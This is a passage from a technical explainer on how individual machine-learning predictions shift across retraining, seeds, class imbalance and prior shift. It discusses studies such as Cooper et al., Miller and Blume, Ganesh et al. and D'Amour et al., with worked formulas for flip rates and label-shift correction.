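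These percentages count anyone affected by at least one of the removals, so they would rise if the experiment removed more examples, and they are not comparable with flip rates. They may also include effects unrelated to what the model learned from the removed person. Black and Fredrikson fixed the seed, but deleting a row still changes which examples share a batch later in training, and the order of the data can alter a network by itself. That would explain why the man and the woman have so little in common. Feldman and Zhang averaged over thousands of runs, which cancels out such chance effects, and the pairs they found mostly do look alike. The face-matching figure is the least reliable, because the program also generated new pairs of faces during training. Black and Fredrikson acknowledge this extra source of variation and report similar behaviour with a smaller, fixed set of pairs.

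### Measuring how far one person's prediction moves

Removing examples one by one takes a lot of computation and tests only the smallest possible change to a sample. Researchers more commonly train many models, each on its own sample, and compare their predictions for the same person.

For predicted risks, the comparison can use the *prediction interval width*, which is the difference between the highest and lowest risks that the models predict for a person, after discarding the top 2.5% and bottom 2.5% of predictions. If a patient's risk ranges from 0.10 to 0.35 in the middle 95% of models, the width is 0.25.

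For yes-or-no decisions there is the decision flip rate, already defined as the share of pairs of models that disagree. If B₀ of B models say no and B₁ say yes, then

flip rate = 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) use the share of pairs of models that agree, which they call *self-consistency*. Self-consistency and the flip rate always add up to one. If 100 models split 70 to 30 over a patient, 70 × 30 = 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 0.42 and the self-consistency is 0.58. The highest possible flip rate is 0.505, from a 50–50 split, so 0.42 is close to the worst case. A self-consistency of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 85 to 15.

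None of these measures uses the true label, so the always-negative rule has a self-consistency of 1 for every patient.

Cooper and colleagues measured self-consistency on datasets that researchers commonly use to study whether algorithms treat demographic groups equally. They split each dataset into training and test sets ten times, and for each split they trained 101 models on bootstrap copies of the training set. One dataset, COMPAS, is used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. With random forests (collections of decision trees that vote), about half of the people in the COMPAS test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, which means that equally legitimate models were split roughly evenly on how to classify them.

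On the census data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than predictions for women. This is probably because far fewer women in the dataset have recorded incomes above $50,000, so more of them are easy to classify as negatives.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by vote and made no decision when self-consistency was below 0.75. On the census data, the error rate was close to 40% for the people they set aside and 8% for the rest, compared with 17% for an average single forest. The gap between men and women in the rate of missed positives shrank from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points. In 244,107 records of New York mortgage applications from 2017, the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants rose from only 0.7 points to 1.1, even though both groups' rates fell sharply.

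Most of these datasets showed little disparity between groups across many models. Census income was one of two exceptions. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so a study that trained only a few models could easily report a much larger gap. This is a good argument against measuring fairness on one model. But a defendant faces one model's decision and doesn't benefit if its errors would have cancelled out across a hundred others. Abstaining doesn't solve the problem either, because someone would still have to decide the cases that fell below the cutoff. With random forests, those were almost half of the COMPAS cases.

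### Five hundred heart-attack patients

Cooper and colleagues' experiments show how much decisions change between bootstrap samples, but not how that change depends on the size of the training set. Miller and Blume varied the size in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. They trained each kind of model 100 times on different samples of 500 cases and 100 times on samples of 5,000, and compared the predictions for a fixed set of 10,000 test cases. In another experiment, they kept the training data fixed and changed only the random seed. The models ranged from a logistic regression with 6 parameters to a neural network with two hidden layers and more than 33,000 parameters.

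The first dataset was a simulation with balanced classes and five predictors, of which three carried information. Average performance hardly separated the models. With new samples of 500, mean accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 73.8%, and with 5,000 every model reached 74.0% or 74.1%. The predictions for individuals separated them clearly. For people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the interval widths were:

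| Model | New sample of 500 | New seed, 500 cases | New sample of 5,000 | New seed, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random-order fitting | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

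With 500 training cases, the larger network could give the same person a risk of 0.2 or nearly 0.7, depending on the sample. Ten times as much data narrowed its interval by a factor of 3.2, and the deterministic logistic regression's interval narrowed by the same factor. The boundary formula also predicts this factor, √10, when both classes grow tenfold, although it describes a midpoint between two averages and the network has thousands of parameters.

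Decisions could be stable even when the interval was wide. For people with a true risk between 0.1 and 0.2, the larger network's interval with 500 cases was 0.322 wide, but the flip rate was only 0.002, because the decision threshold was about 0.53 and hardly any predictions reached it. For people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the flip rate was 0.398 with 500 cases and 0.155 with 5,000.

The second dataset came from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The models again performed equally well on the usual averages, with accuracies of about 0.93. Predicting that every patient survives would also give an accuracy of 0.93, so accuracy cannot show that these models are competent, let alone interchangeable. Miller and Blume also compared the models' average loss, which does respond to the predicted probabilities. A sample of 500 patients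 contains only about 35 deaths, and a sample of 5,000 about 350.

As in the simulation, the neural networks' predictions varied more than those of logistic regression. The intervals were widest in the upper tail of predicted risk, far above the decision threshold of about 0.07, probably for two reasons. Few patients have a high risk, so the models have little data to learn from in that range. Both kinds of model also convert an internal score, the log-odds, into a probability along an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero and steepest at 0.5. If retraining moves the log-odds by up to 0.5 in either direction, a predicted risk of 7% can become anything from 4% to 11%, while one of 40% can become anything from 29% to 52%.

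The patient at 40% has by far the wider interval, but all of the predictions in it are above 7%, so the decision never changes. The patient at 7% has a narrow interval that straddles the threshold, so the decision changes constantly. If the hospital used a threshold of 40% instead, perhaps for a dangerous treatment, the decisions that changed would be those for the sickest patients. Unstable predictions at high risk also matter to a doctor who uses the predicted risk itself, since 29% and 52% may call for different conversations with the family.

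Miller and Blume conclude that for the neural networks, changing only the seed causes about as much instability as drawing a new training sample, but their table does not support this for small training sets. With 500 cases, the larger network's interval was 0.137 wide when only the seed changed and 0.491 wide when the sample changed. If the variance scales with the square of the width, changing the seed produced about 8% as much variance as changing the sample. The flip rates, 0.062 and 0.398, were proportionally further apart than the widths.

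The claim is closer to true with 5,000 cases, where the widths were 0.093 and 0.154, and closest for logistic regression fitted in random order, at 0.105 and 0.114. As data accumulates, the effect of the sample shrinks quickly and the effect of the seed shrinks more slowly or not at all, so the seed's share of the total grows. But a training set of 5,000 with 1% positives has only 50 of them, so the sample probably remains the main source of instability for the rare class, though the balanced simulation could not test this.

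### Too few examples, overlapping classes or the ratio itself

Researchers disagree about whether imbalance itself causes these problems or only occurs alongside their causes. The two other causes usually proposed are a shortage of examples from the rare class and overlap between the classes.

In the one-dimensional model, a shortage of rare examples makes the boundary move. The ratio alone does not, since adding healthy examples while keeping the number of sick ones at 100 makes the boundary slightly steadier. The overlap between the classes determines how many decisions change when the boundary moves. If the class averages were 6s apart instead of 2s, the same movement of a halfway boundary would change about one fifty-fifth as many decisions. The ratio matters when the model minimises total errors, because it then pushes the boundary into the rare class, where a small movement affects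 a much larger share of rare cases than of common ones.

In most experiments, class imbalance does little harm by itself. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) reports that Japkowicz and Stephen (2002) and Jo and Japkowicz (2004) found that imbalance degrades performance on small datasets, and that the loss shrinks as the training set grows. Denil and Trappenberg (2011), in *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance*, confirmed this for support vector machines. They generated two-dimensional datasets of 25 to 6,400 examples and independently varied the overlap between classes and the common class's share of the data, which went up to 95%. When the classes were separable and the training set was large, even a 95% majority barely lowered F1. They attributed the losses on small training sets to having too few rare examples to show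 the shape of the rare class.

Overlap alone lowered F1 steadily, but no more than it would for the best possible classifier. Overlap and imbalance together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Performance dropped suddenly when overlap reached about 0.6 on the study's scale from 0 to 1 and the common class made up about 78% of the data. Beyond that point, more training data did not help.

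Denil and Trappenberg's explanation is "covert" overfitting. Where the classes overlap, the learner draws an intricate boundary through a region where many others would score about equally well, so cross-validation cannot detect the mistake. This fits the instability Cooper and colleagues measured, because a new sample would produce a different intricate boundary with the same overall accuracy. The classes in COMPAS are roughly balanced, but nearly a quarter of the decisions were close to coin tosses, so overlap can make decisions arbitrary even without a rare class.

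The sudden drop is weaker evidence of a fault in the learner. Where the common class is denser throughout the region of overlap, a classifier that minimises errors assigns the whole region to the common class and misses every rare case in it. Its F1 would fall sharply even if it were based on the true distributions. Denil and Trappenberg's comparison of the combined loss with the sum of the two separate losses cannot show how much of the excess would occur even with such a classifier.

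Recent studies of real data also suggest that the imbalance ratio alone does not show how much imbalance affects a model. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared three datasets in which a model identifies cell types from gene activity. Giving rare classes more weight helped most on a multiple sclerosis dataset with an imbalance ratio of 603, even though a pancreas dataset had a ratio of 2,822. The smallest classes in both had fewer than ten cells. *QC-SMOTE* (2026) describes imbalance as a problem of geometry as much as of class counts, because it usually occurs alongside overlapping classes, wrong labels and small subgroups.

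The ratio can also vary within a dataset. If a clinic records every healthy person but only one in ten of the sick, the odds of disease in its data are a tenth of the true odds for every kind of patient. The log-odds are then 2.3 too low for everyone, and adding 2.3 corrects them. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) considers the case where the proportion of sick patients recorded depends on their features. If the clinic records one in ten sick patients under fifty but only one in a hundred of the older ones, the older patients need a correction of 4.6, so no single constant works for everyone. Dividing the data by age would make the imbalance more uniform within each part, but each part would have fewer sick patients, so the model fitted to it would vary more from sample to sample.

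The most direct way to separate the effect of the rare class's share from that of its number of examples is to vary both. *Model Behavior and Predictive Stability Under Severe Class Imbalance in High-Dimensional Classification*, a 2026 study, did this with data simulated from the Human Lung Cell Atlas, a reference collection of lung cells. It combined five proportions of the rare cell type with four sample sizes and repeated the train-test split for each combination. A design like this allows a comparison between, for example, 1% of 10,000 cells and 10% of 1,000, which both give 100 rare cells. If recall and its spread were the same in both, the number of rare cells would be responsible, rather than their share.

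The study's main conclusion is that learners differ in how they respond to imbalance and sample size. The elastic net, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, had unstable recall of the rare type under extreme imbalance, and its recall did not rise steadily as the rare type became more common. Some of that irregularity could be noise, because extreme imbalance also leaves few rare cells in the test set. A small neural network improved fastest as the sample and the rare share grew, random forests improved more gradually, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, was comparatively stable. These patterns should have been more alike if the ratio or the number of examples acted alone and affected every learner in the same way.

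Other comparisons agree about boosted trees but not about neural networks. *Robustness and Scalability Of Machine Learning for Imbalanced Clinical Data* (2025) found XGBoost the most stable across imbalance levels on seven clinical prediction tasks, while neural networks designed for tabular data deteriorated more sharply. Ahmad (2025) found that classification became harder as the data grew more complex and the rare class shrank, and that boosted ensembles and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables, held up better than traditional classifiers. The lung-cell data have many more features than a typical clinical table, and the networks differed in design, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

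In the clinical comparison, a model is "stable" if its score changes little as the classes become more unequal. A stable model could still give different predictions for the same individual after retraining.

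## Retraining on the same data with a different seed

Two training runs on identical data usually produce different networks, because training involves random choices. The weights start at random values. The program shuffles the examples before each pass through the training set (epoch), which determines which examples share a batch and which batches come last. Some training procedures also switch off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step (dropout) or randomly crop and flip images (data augmentation).

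Fixing the seed fixes these choices, but Puetz and colleagues, who repeated all their experiments with ten seeds, warn that two runs with the same seed may still not match exactly. This can happen because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and a different order of addition gives a slightly different rounding error. Such small differences can grow, and Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much disagreement between two networks as changing the whole seed, although this depends on how long training lasts.

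### Why the last batches matter

After each batch, training moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. Near the end of training, a single weight w with best value w* behaves roughly like this:

new w = w − η × [ h(w − w*) + noise ],

where η is the step size, h measures how sharply the loss rises away from w*, and the noise comes from the particular examples in the batch. Each step also pulls the weight back towards w*, so the effect of a batch shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηh with every later batch. If ηh is 0.01, a batch keeps 37% of its effect after 100 more batches and almost none after 1,000. The starting weights fade in the same way. Real networks can settle in different places depending on where they start, so this model exaggerates the fading, but it shows why recent batches can count for so much.

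The last batches of a training run represent a common group more reliably than a rare one. If each batch has 128 examples and the rare group makes up 1% of the data, the last ten batches contain about 13 rare examples on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so one run could easily have 7 and another 19. A group that makes up half of the data would average 640 examples in those batches, with a standard deviation of 18. The rare group's influence on the final steps therefore varies by about 28% from run to run, compared with about 3% for the common group. When this variation moves the decision boundary, decisions change for a larger share of the rare group than of the common group, as they do when the training sample changes.

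### Fifty runs in three conditions

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effects of the starting weights and the data order. Their main task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from ten features in census data on 195,665 Californians. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units and trained for 300 epochs in batches of 128. They kept the split between training and test data fixed.

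They measured fairness with average odds, the mean of the gaps between men and women in recall and in false positive rate. They trained 50 networks in each of three conditions. When both the starting weights and the data order changed between runs, average odds varied widely, while F1 varied much less. Changing only the data order reproduced the wide spread in average odds, but changing only the starting weights did not.

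The scores from individual epochs show the same pattern. Ganesh and colleagues correlated the average odds of every pair of runs from epoch 100 to epoch 300, after accuracy had levelled off. The correlation averaged 0.94 for runs with the same data order but different starting weights, and 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights but different data orders. Results were similar on two other tasks, predicting employment and detecting smiles in photographs. Average odds was still fluctuating at the end of a 3,000-epoch run.

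To test the effect of the last batches directly, the researchers took 1,000 saved networks from different runs and epochs and trained each for one more epoch, with the data in the same order. The networks ended with nearly the same average odds, regardless of their earlier training. Reusing an order from the end of an unusually fair epoch made them fairer, while one from an unfair epoch made them less fair. The researchers could also control fairness by choosing which examples came last, for instance by ending an epoch with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This left the dataset unchanged, and overall accuracy hardly moved unless the proportions were extreme. Someone who controls only the order of the data could use the same method to make a model less fair.

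This is strong evidence about data order, but the evidence that rarity causes the instability is weaker. Ganesh and colleagues counted the people whose predicted class changed at least once after epoch 100. The smaller a group was in the training data, the larger the share of its members whose predictions changed. The share among high-earning women, the smallest group, was almost twice that of any other group. Two methods of estimating the uncertainty of individual predictions ranked the groups in the same order. The smallest group was also the least stable on the other two tasks.

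However, high-earning women may also be harder to classify. Sex was one of the network's inputs, and relatively few women in the data earned more than $50,000, so the network would tend to place even high-earning women closer to the decision boundary. People close to the boundary are more likely to be classified differently after retraining. Removing men or low-earning women until the groups were equal and measuring the changes again would have helped to separate the two explanations.

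Repeating a training run 50 times takes a lot of compute for a large network, so Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring the spread in scores across the late epochs of a single run. On the income task, they compared the scores from 200 runs with the scores from epochs 100 to 300 of one run. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.07, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p = 0.712. They wrongly describe this p-value as the probability that the distributions are the same. With about 200 scores in each sample, the test would have missed any difference smaller than about 0.14.

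The shortcut also depends on how the network trains. Many recipes reduce the step size towards the end, as Puetz and colleagues did after epochs 60 and 80. The weights then move less between late epochs, so one run could look steady even if separate runs differed. A single run also cannot show the effect of the starting weights, and studies disagree about how large that effect is. In Jordan's summary of earlier work, two studies found that the starting weights contributed more than data order to disagreement between runs, while Bouthillier and colleagues found the reverse. The larger effect of data order in the census experiments may therefore not hold for larger networks.

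### Nine sensors, ten seeds

Puetz and colleagues looked for the same kind of instability in sparsely covered parts of the target range. They used nine tasks in which a network estimates a physical quantity, such as heart rate, air pollution or the sideways velocity of a car, from other sensor readings. They divided each target range into bins of equal width, trained with ten seeds, and measured how much the average error in each bin varied between seeds. Bins with fewer examples had more variable errors on every task, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.95. The best method designed for imbalanced targets showed almost the same pattern or a stronger one on each task, even where it had reduced the average error in the sparse parts of the range.

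But these correlations use counts of test examples, and an average over few test examples varies more even if every prediction is equally unstable. Suppose each prediction's absolute error varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 units, independently of the others. The average error then has a standard deviation of 0.16 in a bin of 1,000 examples and 1.6 in a bin of 10. Across many bins, this effect alone would produce a rank correlation of −1 and a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Puetz and colleagues report roughly straight lines on many tasks.

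Their published averages allow a rough check. For PM10, a measure of particles in the air, the 95% interval for the mean error over ten seeds is ±0.57 units in the well-covered part of the range and ±36.5 units in the sparsest part. If individual predictions were equally unstable in both parts and varied independently, this 64-fold difference would require about 4,100 times as many test examples in the well-covered part. The whole test set has 5,048 examples, so the sparsest part could contain only one, and it almost certainly contains more. Predictions of extreme pollution therefore probably do vary more from seed to seed. They are also much less accurate, with a mean error of 292 units compared with 38. For heart rate, the interval is only four times as wide in the sparsest part. Having sixteen times as many test examples in the well-covered part would explain that, and this is easily possible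 in a test set of 12,940.

Part of the spread may come from how the experiment chose its final models. Each seed also selected a different tenth of the training data for validation, and the researchers kept the version of the network with the lowest average error on that tenth. Common values dominate this average, so the choice depended little on how well each version predicted rare values. Computing each example's standard deviation across seeds, then averaging within a bin, would remove the effect of test-set size but not the effect of how the models were chosen.

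The correlations also don't measure how large the instability is. On one of the car tasks, UVote, a method that combines several prediction heads, reduced the interval for the overall balanced error from ±0.103 to ±0.0016. The rank correlation hardly changed, because sparse bins were still less stable than dense ones. Training the same network on squared error instead of absolute error reduced the standard deviation across seeds on this task from roughly 0.17 to 0.004. Having few examples in a range therefore doesn't by itself determine how much its error varies.

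### Models that tie on the ordinary test set

Many of these differences are possible because models can behave differently and still get the same test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it could produce many models that perform equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. The paper compares such a procedure to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. A related term, *predictive multiplicity*, means that equally accurate models give the same person or input different predictions.

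The rarer a class is, the less overall accuracy constrains performance on it. If a class makes up a share π of the test data and two models make identical predictions on all other examples, a difference of ε in accuracy corresponds to a difference of ε/π in recall on that class. For a class with a 1% share, two models whose accuracy differs by 0.1 percentage points can differ by 10 points in recall. Overall accuracy does not constrain performance on a condition that is missing from the test set.

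D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults that every model trained on the same data would share. For example, surgeons sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and any accurate model trained on such photographs would learn to use the ink. All of these models would fail on photographs without ink. Underspecified models fail in different ways, so the way to detect the problem is to train several copies and compare their failures.

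Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. They tested the copies on 3,712 ordinary images and on 287 images from a camera type missing from the training data. The area under the ROC curve varied more across the copies on the new camera type, with a one-sided p of 0.007 for the difference in spread. As described, the test allows for uncertainty in both standard deviations, but not for the extra spread caused by the new camera's test set being one-thirteenth the size. A comparison of two of the networks is more convincing, because their predicted probabilities matched the true rates of disease almost equally well for each familiar camera type but differed greatly in how well they matched for the new one.

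The evidence on patients from rare groups is weaker. The researchers trained ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions, then measured each copy's accuracy separately by skin type. To test whether the spread in accuracy across copies differed between skin types only by chance, they shuffled the skin-type labels many times and recalculated the spread each time.

| Skin type | Test cases | p-value for the observed spread |
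|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

The models' results varied noticeably more than noise would predict only on type IV, which made up about a fifth of the test set. If noise were the only cause and the tests were independent, at least one of the four p-values would be this low about 11% of the time. The 109 cases were too few to show whether the models really differed on type V, the rarest type in the table. D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. The retina experiment therefore supports the claim that models diverge under an unseen condition, but the skin experiment doesn't establish that they diverge on a rare type.

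### Is variation between runs harmless?

Jordan argues that variation between runs is harmless and inevitable. Jordan scored the 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks separately on each half of the test set. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the second. After full training, errors on different images were also nearly independent, so the differences between runs mostly averaged out over a large population of images. Choosing the best of many seeds therefore gains almost nothing, and one run is enough to judge a training procedure.

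The variation is inevitable because of a property called class calibration. Take all the cases that a share q of runs label positive. If the runs are calibrated as a group, a share q of these cases really are positive. The average error rate on them is then

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which is also the rate at which two runs disagree about them. Over all cases, the disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate. The variance for each case is q(1 − q), or half the error rate, so with independent errors the variance of accuracy on n test cases is the error rate divided by 2n. Runs can stop disagreeing only if they stop making errors or lose their calibration.

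These premises concern average accuracy on data from the training population, and the main experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are not heavily imbalanced. True accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. If the standard deviation were the same on a dataset where one class makes up 1% of the examples, recall on that class could still have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, or more if changes in accuracy on the common class offset the changes in recall.

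The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful for rare groups. In the census experiments, the last batches moved the results for a whole group together, which makes errors within the group correlated. Jordan found correlated errors in networks that had trained too briefly. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected if errors were independent. A rare class contributes few examples per epoch, so it might stay undertrained for longer, although Jordan's experiment didn't test this.

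There is little dispute about shifted data. Jordan reports that true performance varies substantially between runs when the test data come from a different population, which agrees with the retina experiment. D'Amour and colleagues found the same with 50 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks' accuracies on the ordinary test images differed no more than randomly distributed errors would predict (p = 0.203), but they differed more than predicted on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings (p = 0.002). Pairs of networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the unusual ones.

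Even where every premise holds, the variation may still harm the people affected. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people in the screening program are borderline and the rest are clearly healthy. Half of the borderline people are sick, and each run flags each borderline person independently with a probability of one half. The runs are calibrated, their errors are independent, and each is about 99% accurate. But on average, two runs disagree about 100 people, including 50 of the program's 100 sick people.

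*Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) recommends comparing networks' outputs before applying the threshold, since these also show how close each decision was. Jordan's argument is a good reason not to search for a lucky seed, but it doesn't show that two runs would classify an individual patient the same way.

### Large pretrained models

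Large pretrained models can still depend on chance when they learn from few labelled examples, even though they have already learned general features from other data. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviewed 415 papers on learning from few labels, typically at most 50 per class. Fine-tuned language models could score very differently from one run to the next. When a model was given a few labelled examples in its prompt, with no further training, changing their order could reduce its results from excellent to random guessing. Most of these studies have few labels overall, not just in one class, so they closely match absolute rarity but not relative rarity.

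In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) tested seven pretrained models on the imbalanced task of identifying infrastructure, such as airports and power substations, in satellite images. They trained each model on the same data with three different seeds, giving rare classes more weight in the loss. OlmoEarth was pretrained on satellite data and DINOv3 on 1.7 billion ordinary web images. The table compares their F1 scores after fine-tuning with those of a small network trained from scratch.

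| Class | From scratch | OlmoEarth | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 0.686 ± 0.026 | 0.843 ± 0.019 | 0.853 ± 0.014 |
| Train station | 0.540 ± 0.006 | 0.719 ± 0.020 | 0.821 ± 0.005 |
| Distribution substation | 0.259 ± 0.051 | 0.328 ± 0.015 | 0.275 ± 0.031 |
| Substation, type not stated | 0.248 ± 0.052 | 0.385 ± 0.101 | 0.462 ± 0.010 |
| Average of all ten classes | 0.392 ± 0.005 | 0.540 ± 0.016 | 0.579 ± 0.002 |

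DINOv3 varies least of the three models. Its standard deviation for a single class averages about 0.014, roughly half that of the network trained from scratch, but DINOv3 also has far more parameters, so pretraining may not be the only reason. Much of the remaining variation is not visible in its macro average, which varies by only 0.002, while its score for distribution substations varies by 0.031. These individual values are rough, because a standard deviation calculated from three runs can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

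Guthrie and colleagues attribute the variation between seeds to class imbalance and the random starting weights of the final layer. They found that a network with random, untrained features varied about as much as the pretrained models did. This suggests that the variation isn't specific to pretrained models, but it doesn't show that imbalance causes it, because every condition in the study used imbalanced data, including the one with 30% of the training labels, which kept the same class proportions. A balanced control would have to keep the number of images fixed and change only the proportions. The substations also look nearly identical at the resolution of the images, and many of their labels are unreliable, so overlap and labelling errors could explain their unstable scores even if rarity had no effect.

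Studies that only fine-tune a model leave out the randomness of pretraining, because every run starts from the same pretrained network. D'Amour and colleagues included it by pretraining the language model BERT five times and fine-tuning each copy 20 times. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 0.960 to 0.965. But the correlation between each model's tendency to link professions with women and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it differed systematically between the five pretrained copies.

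## When the frequency of the rare class changes

Even without retraining, a model can perform differently when it is used on a different population. The simplest difference is how common the disease is. For example, a hospital might train its screening model during an outbreak and keep using it afterwards, when a tenth as many people are sick.

Prior shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each class, while P(x given y), the distribution of features within each class, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that the assumption of a fixed P(x given y) suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. During a pneumonia epidemic, more people have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. A patient with a cough is therefore much more likely to have pneumonia than in an ordinary month.

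The assumption is strict, and real examples often break it. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, describes a model trained at a referral hospital, where a disease is common, and then used in primary care, where it is rare. But referred patients are probably also sicker, so the mix of cases within the disease class changes along with its size. Alsulaimawi also expects the model's specificity to fall in primary care. Pure prior shift cannot cause that, because specificity depends only on how the model classifies healthy people, whose features stay the same under prior shift. A fall in specificity would be evidence that the clinic's healthy patients differ from the hospital's.

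### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a share π of the population is sick, and the model has recall r and specificity s. It correctly flags a share πr of the population and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)(1 − s), so

precision = πr / [ πr + (1 − π)(1 − s) ].

For a model with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, screening 10,000 people gives these results on average:

| Frequency of the disease | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
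|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 0.64 | 93.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 0.14 | 94.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 0.016 | 95.0% |

Recall and specificity are the same in every row, and the ROC area is too, because the model ranks sick people above healthy ones equally well. But an alarm that is probably right when 10% of people are sick is almost certainly wrong when 0.1% are. Accuracy rises slightly as the disease becomes rarer, because the model is wrong less often on healthy people than on sick ones, and healthy people make up more of the sample. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn that comparing accuracy between samples with different disease frequencies is generally not meaningful.

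The same formula is easier to use with odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus itself:

odds that an alarm is correct = [ π / (1 − π) ] × [ r / (1 − s) ].

The last factor is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for this model. When the disease becomes rarer, precision falls unless this factor increases. To have a precision of 0.64 at a frequency of 1%, the model would need a factor of 176, which at the same recall means a specificity of about 99.5%.

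### Correcting the probabilities

A predicted probability also becomes wrong when the frequency changes, but there is a simple correction. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular person is sick are

odds of disease given x = [ π / (1 − π) ] × [ P(x given sick) / P(x given healthy) ].

Prior shift leaves the second factor, the likelihood ratio, alone. If the frequency was π in training and is π′ now, then

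new odds = old odds × [ π′ / (1 − π′) ] / [ π / (1 − π) ].

Suppose the frequency falls from 10% to 1%. The prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so the hospital must divide every patient's odds by 11. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become 0.136, a probability of 0.12. To make the same decisions, the hospital could instead leave the predictions as they are and raise its threshold from 0.5 to 11/12, or about 0.917.

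Correcting for a change of prior multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so the order of the patients stays the same. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, prove this and conclude that a change of prior cannot improve the trade-off between recall and false alarms. The correction recalibrates the probabilities and sets a sensible threshold, but it cannot separate sick people from healthy ones any better than the original model did.

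The correction also needs the original probabilities to be right. Unless 60% of the training-period patients with a score of 0.60 were sick, dividing their odds by 11 gives a wrong answer too. Flores and colleagues note that when there is a single known cost ratio and frequency, the score only has to be accurate near the decision threshold, but uncertainty about the frequency widens the range over which it must be accurate. In the example, if the new frequency could be anything from 1% to 10%, the threshold on the original score could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.917. If the model was trained with few positives, there may be few cases in that range to check its scores against. Models trained on artificially rebalanced classes need the same correction, because their training frequency differs from the real one.

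### Estimating the new frequency without labels

The hospital may not know the new frequency, because finding out who is sick takes time and money. But it can estimate the frequency from the model's predictions for its new patients, using a procedure that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002. The procedure starts with the training frequency as its estimate, uses that estimate to correct each new patient's probability, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

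Lipton and colleagues need only the model's decisions, so the model can be a black box and its probabilities can be badly wrong. For two classes their method is one line of algebra. If a share q of the new patients are sick, the model flags a share

m = qr + (1 − q)(1 − s), which gives q = [ m − (1 − s) ] / [ r − (1 − s) ].

The hospital measures the recall r and specificity s on old labelled data, and the fraction of patients flagged, m, on new unlabelled data. If the model with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 5.75% of the new patients, the estimated share who are sick is (0.0575 − 0.05)/0.75, or 1%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from the confusion matrix. The method works only if every class in the new data appeared in training and the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible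 when the model flags sick and healthy people at different rates.

The share of cases a model flags can be very different from the share that are truly positive. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, and they suspect that the true share is even higher. They would be right if, for example, the model had a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.04%. It would then flag 0.1% of patients when 0.1% were sick, but 8.3% would be sick if it flagged 5%.

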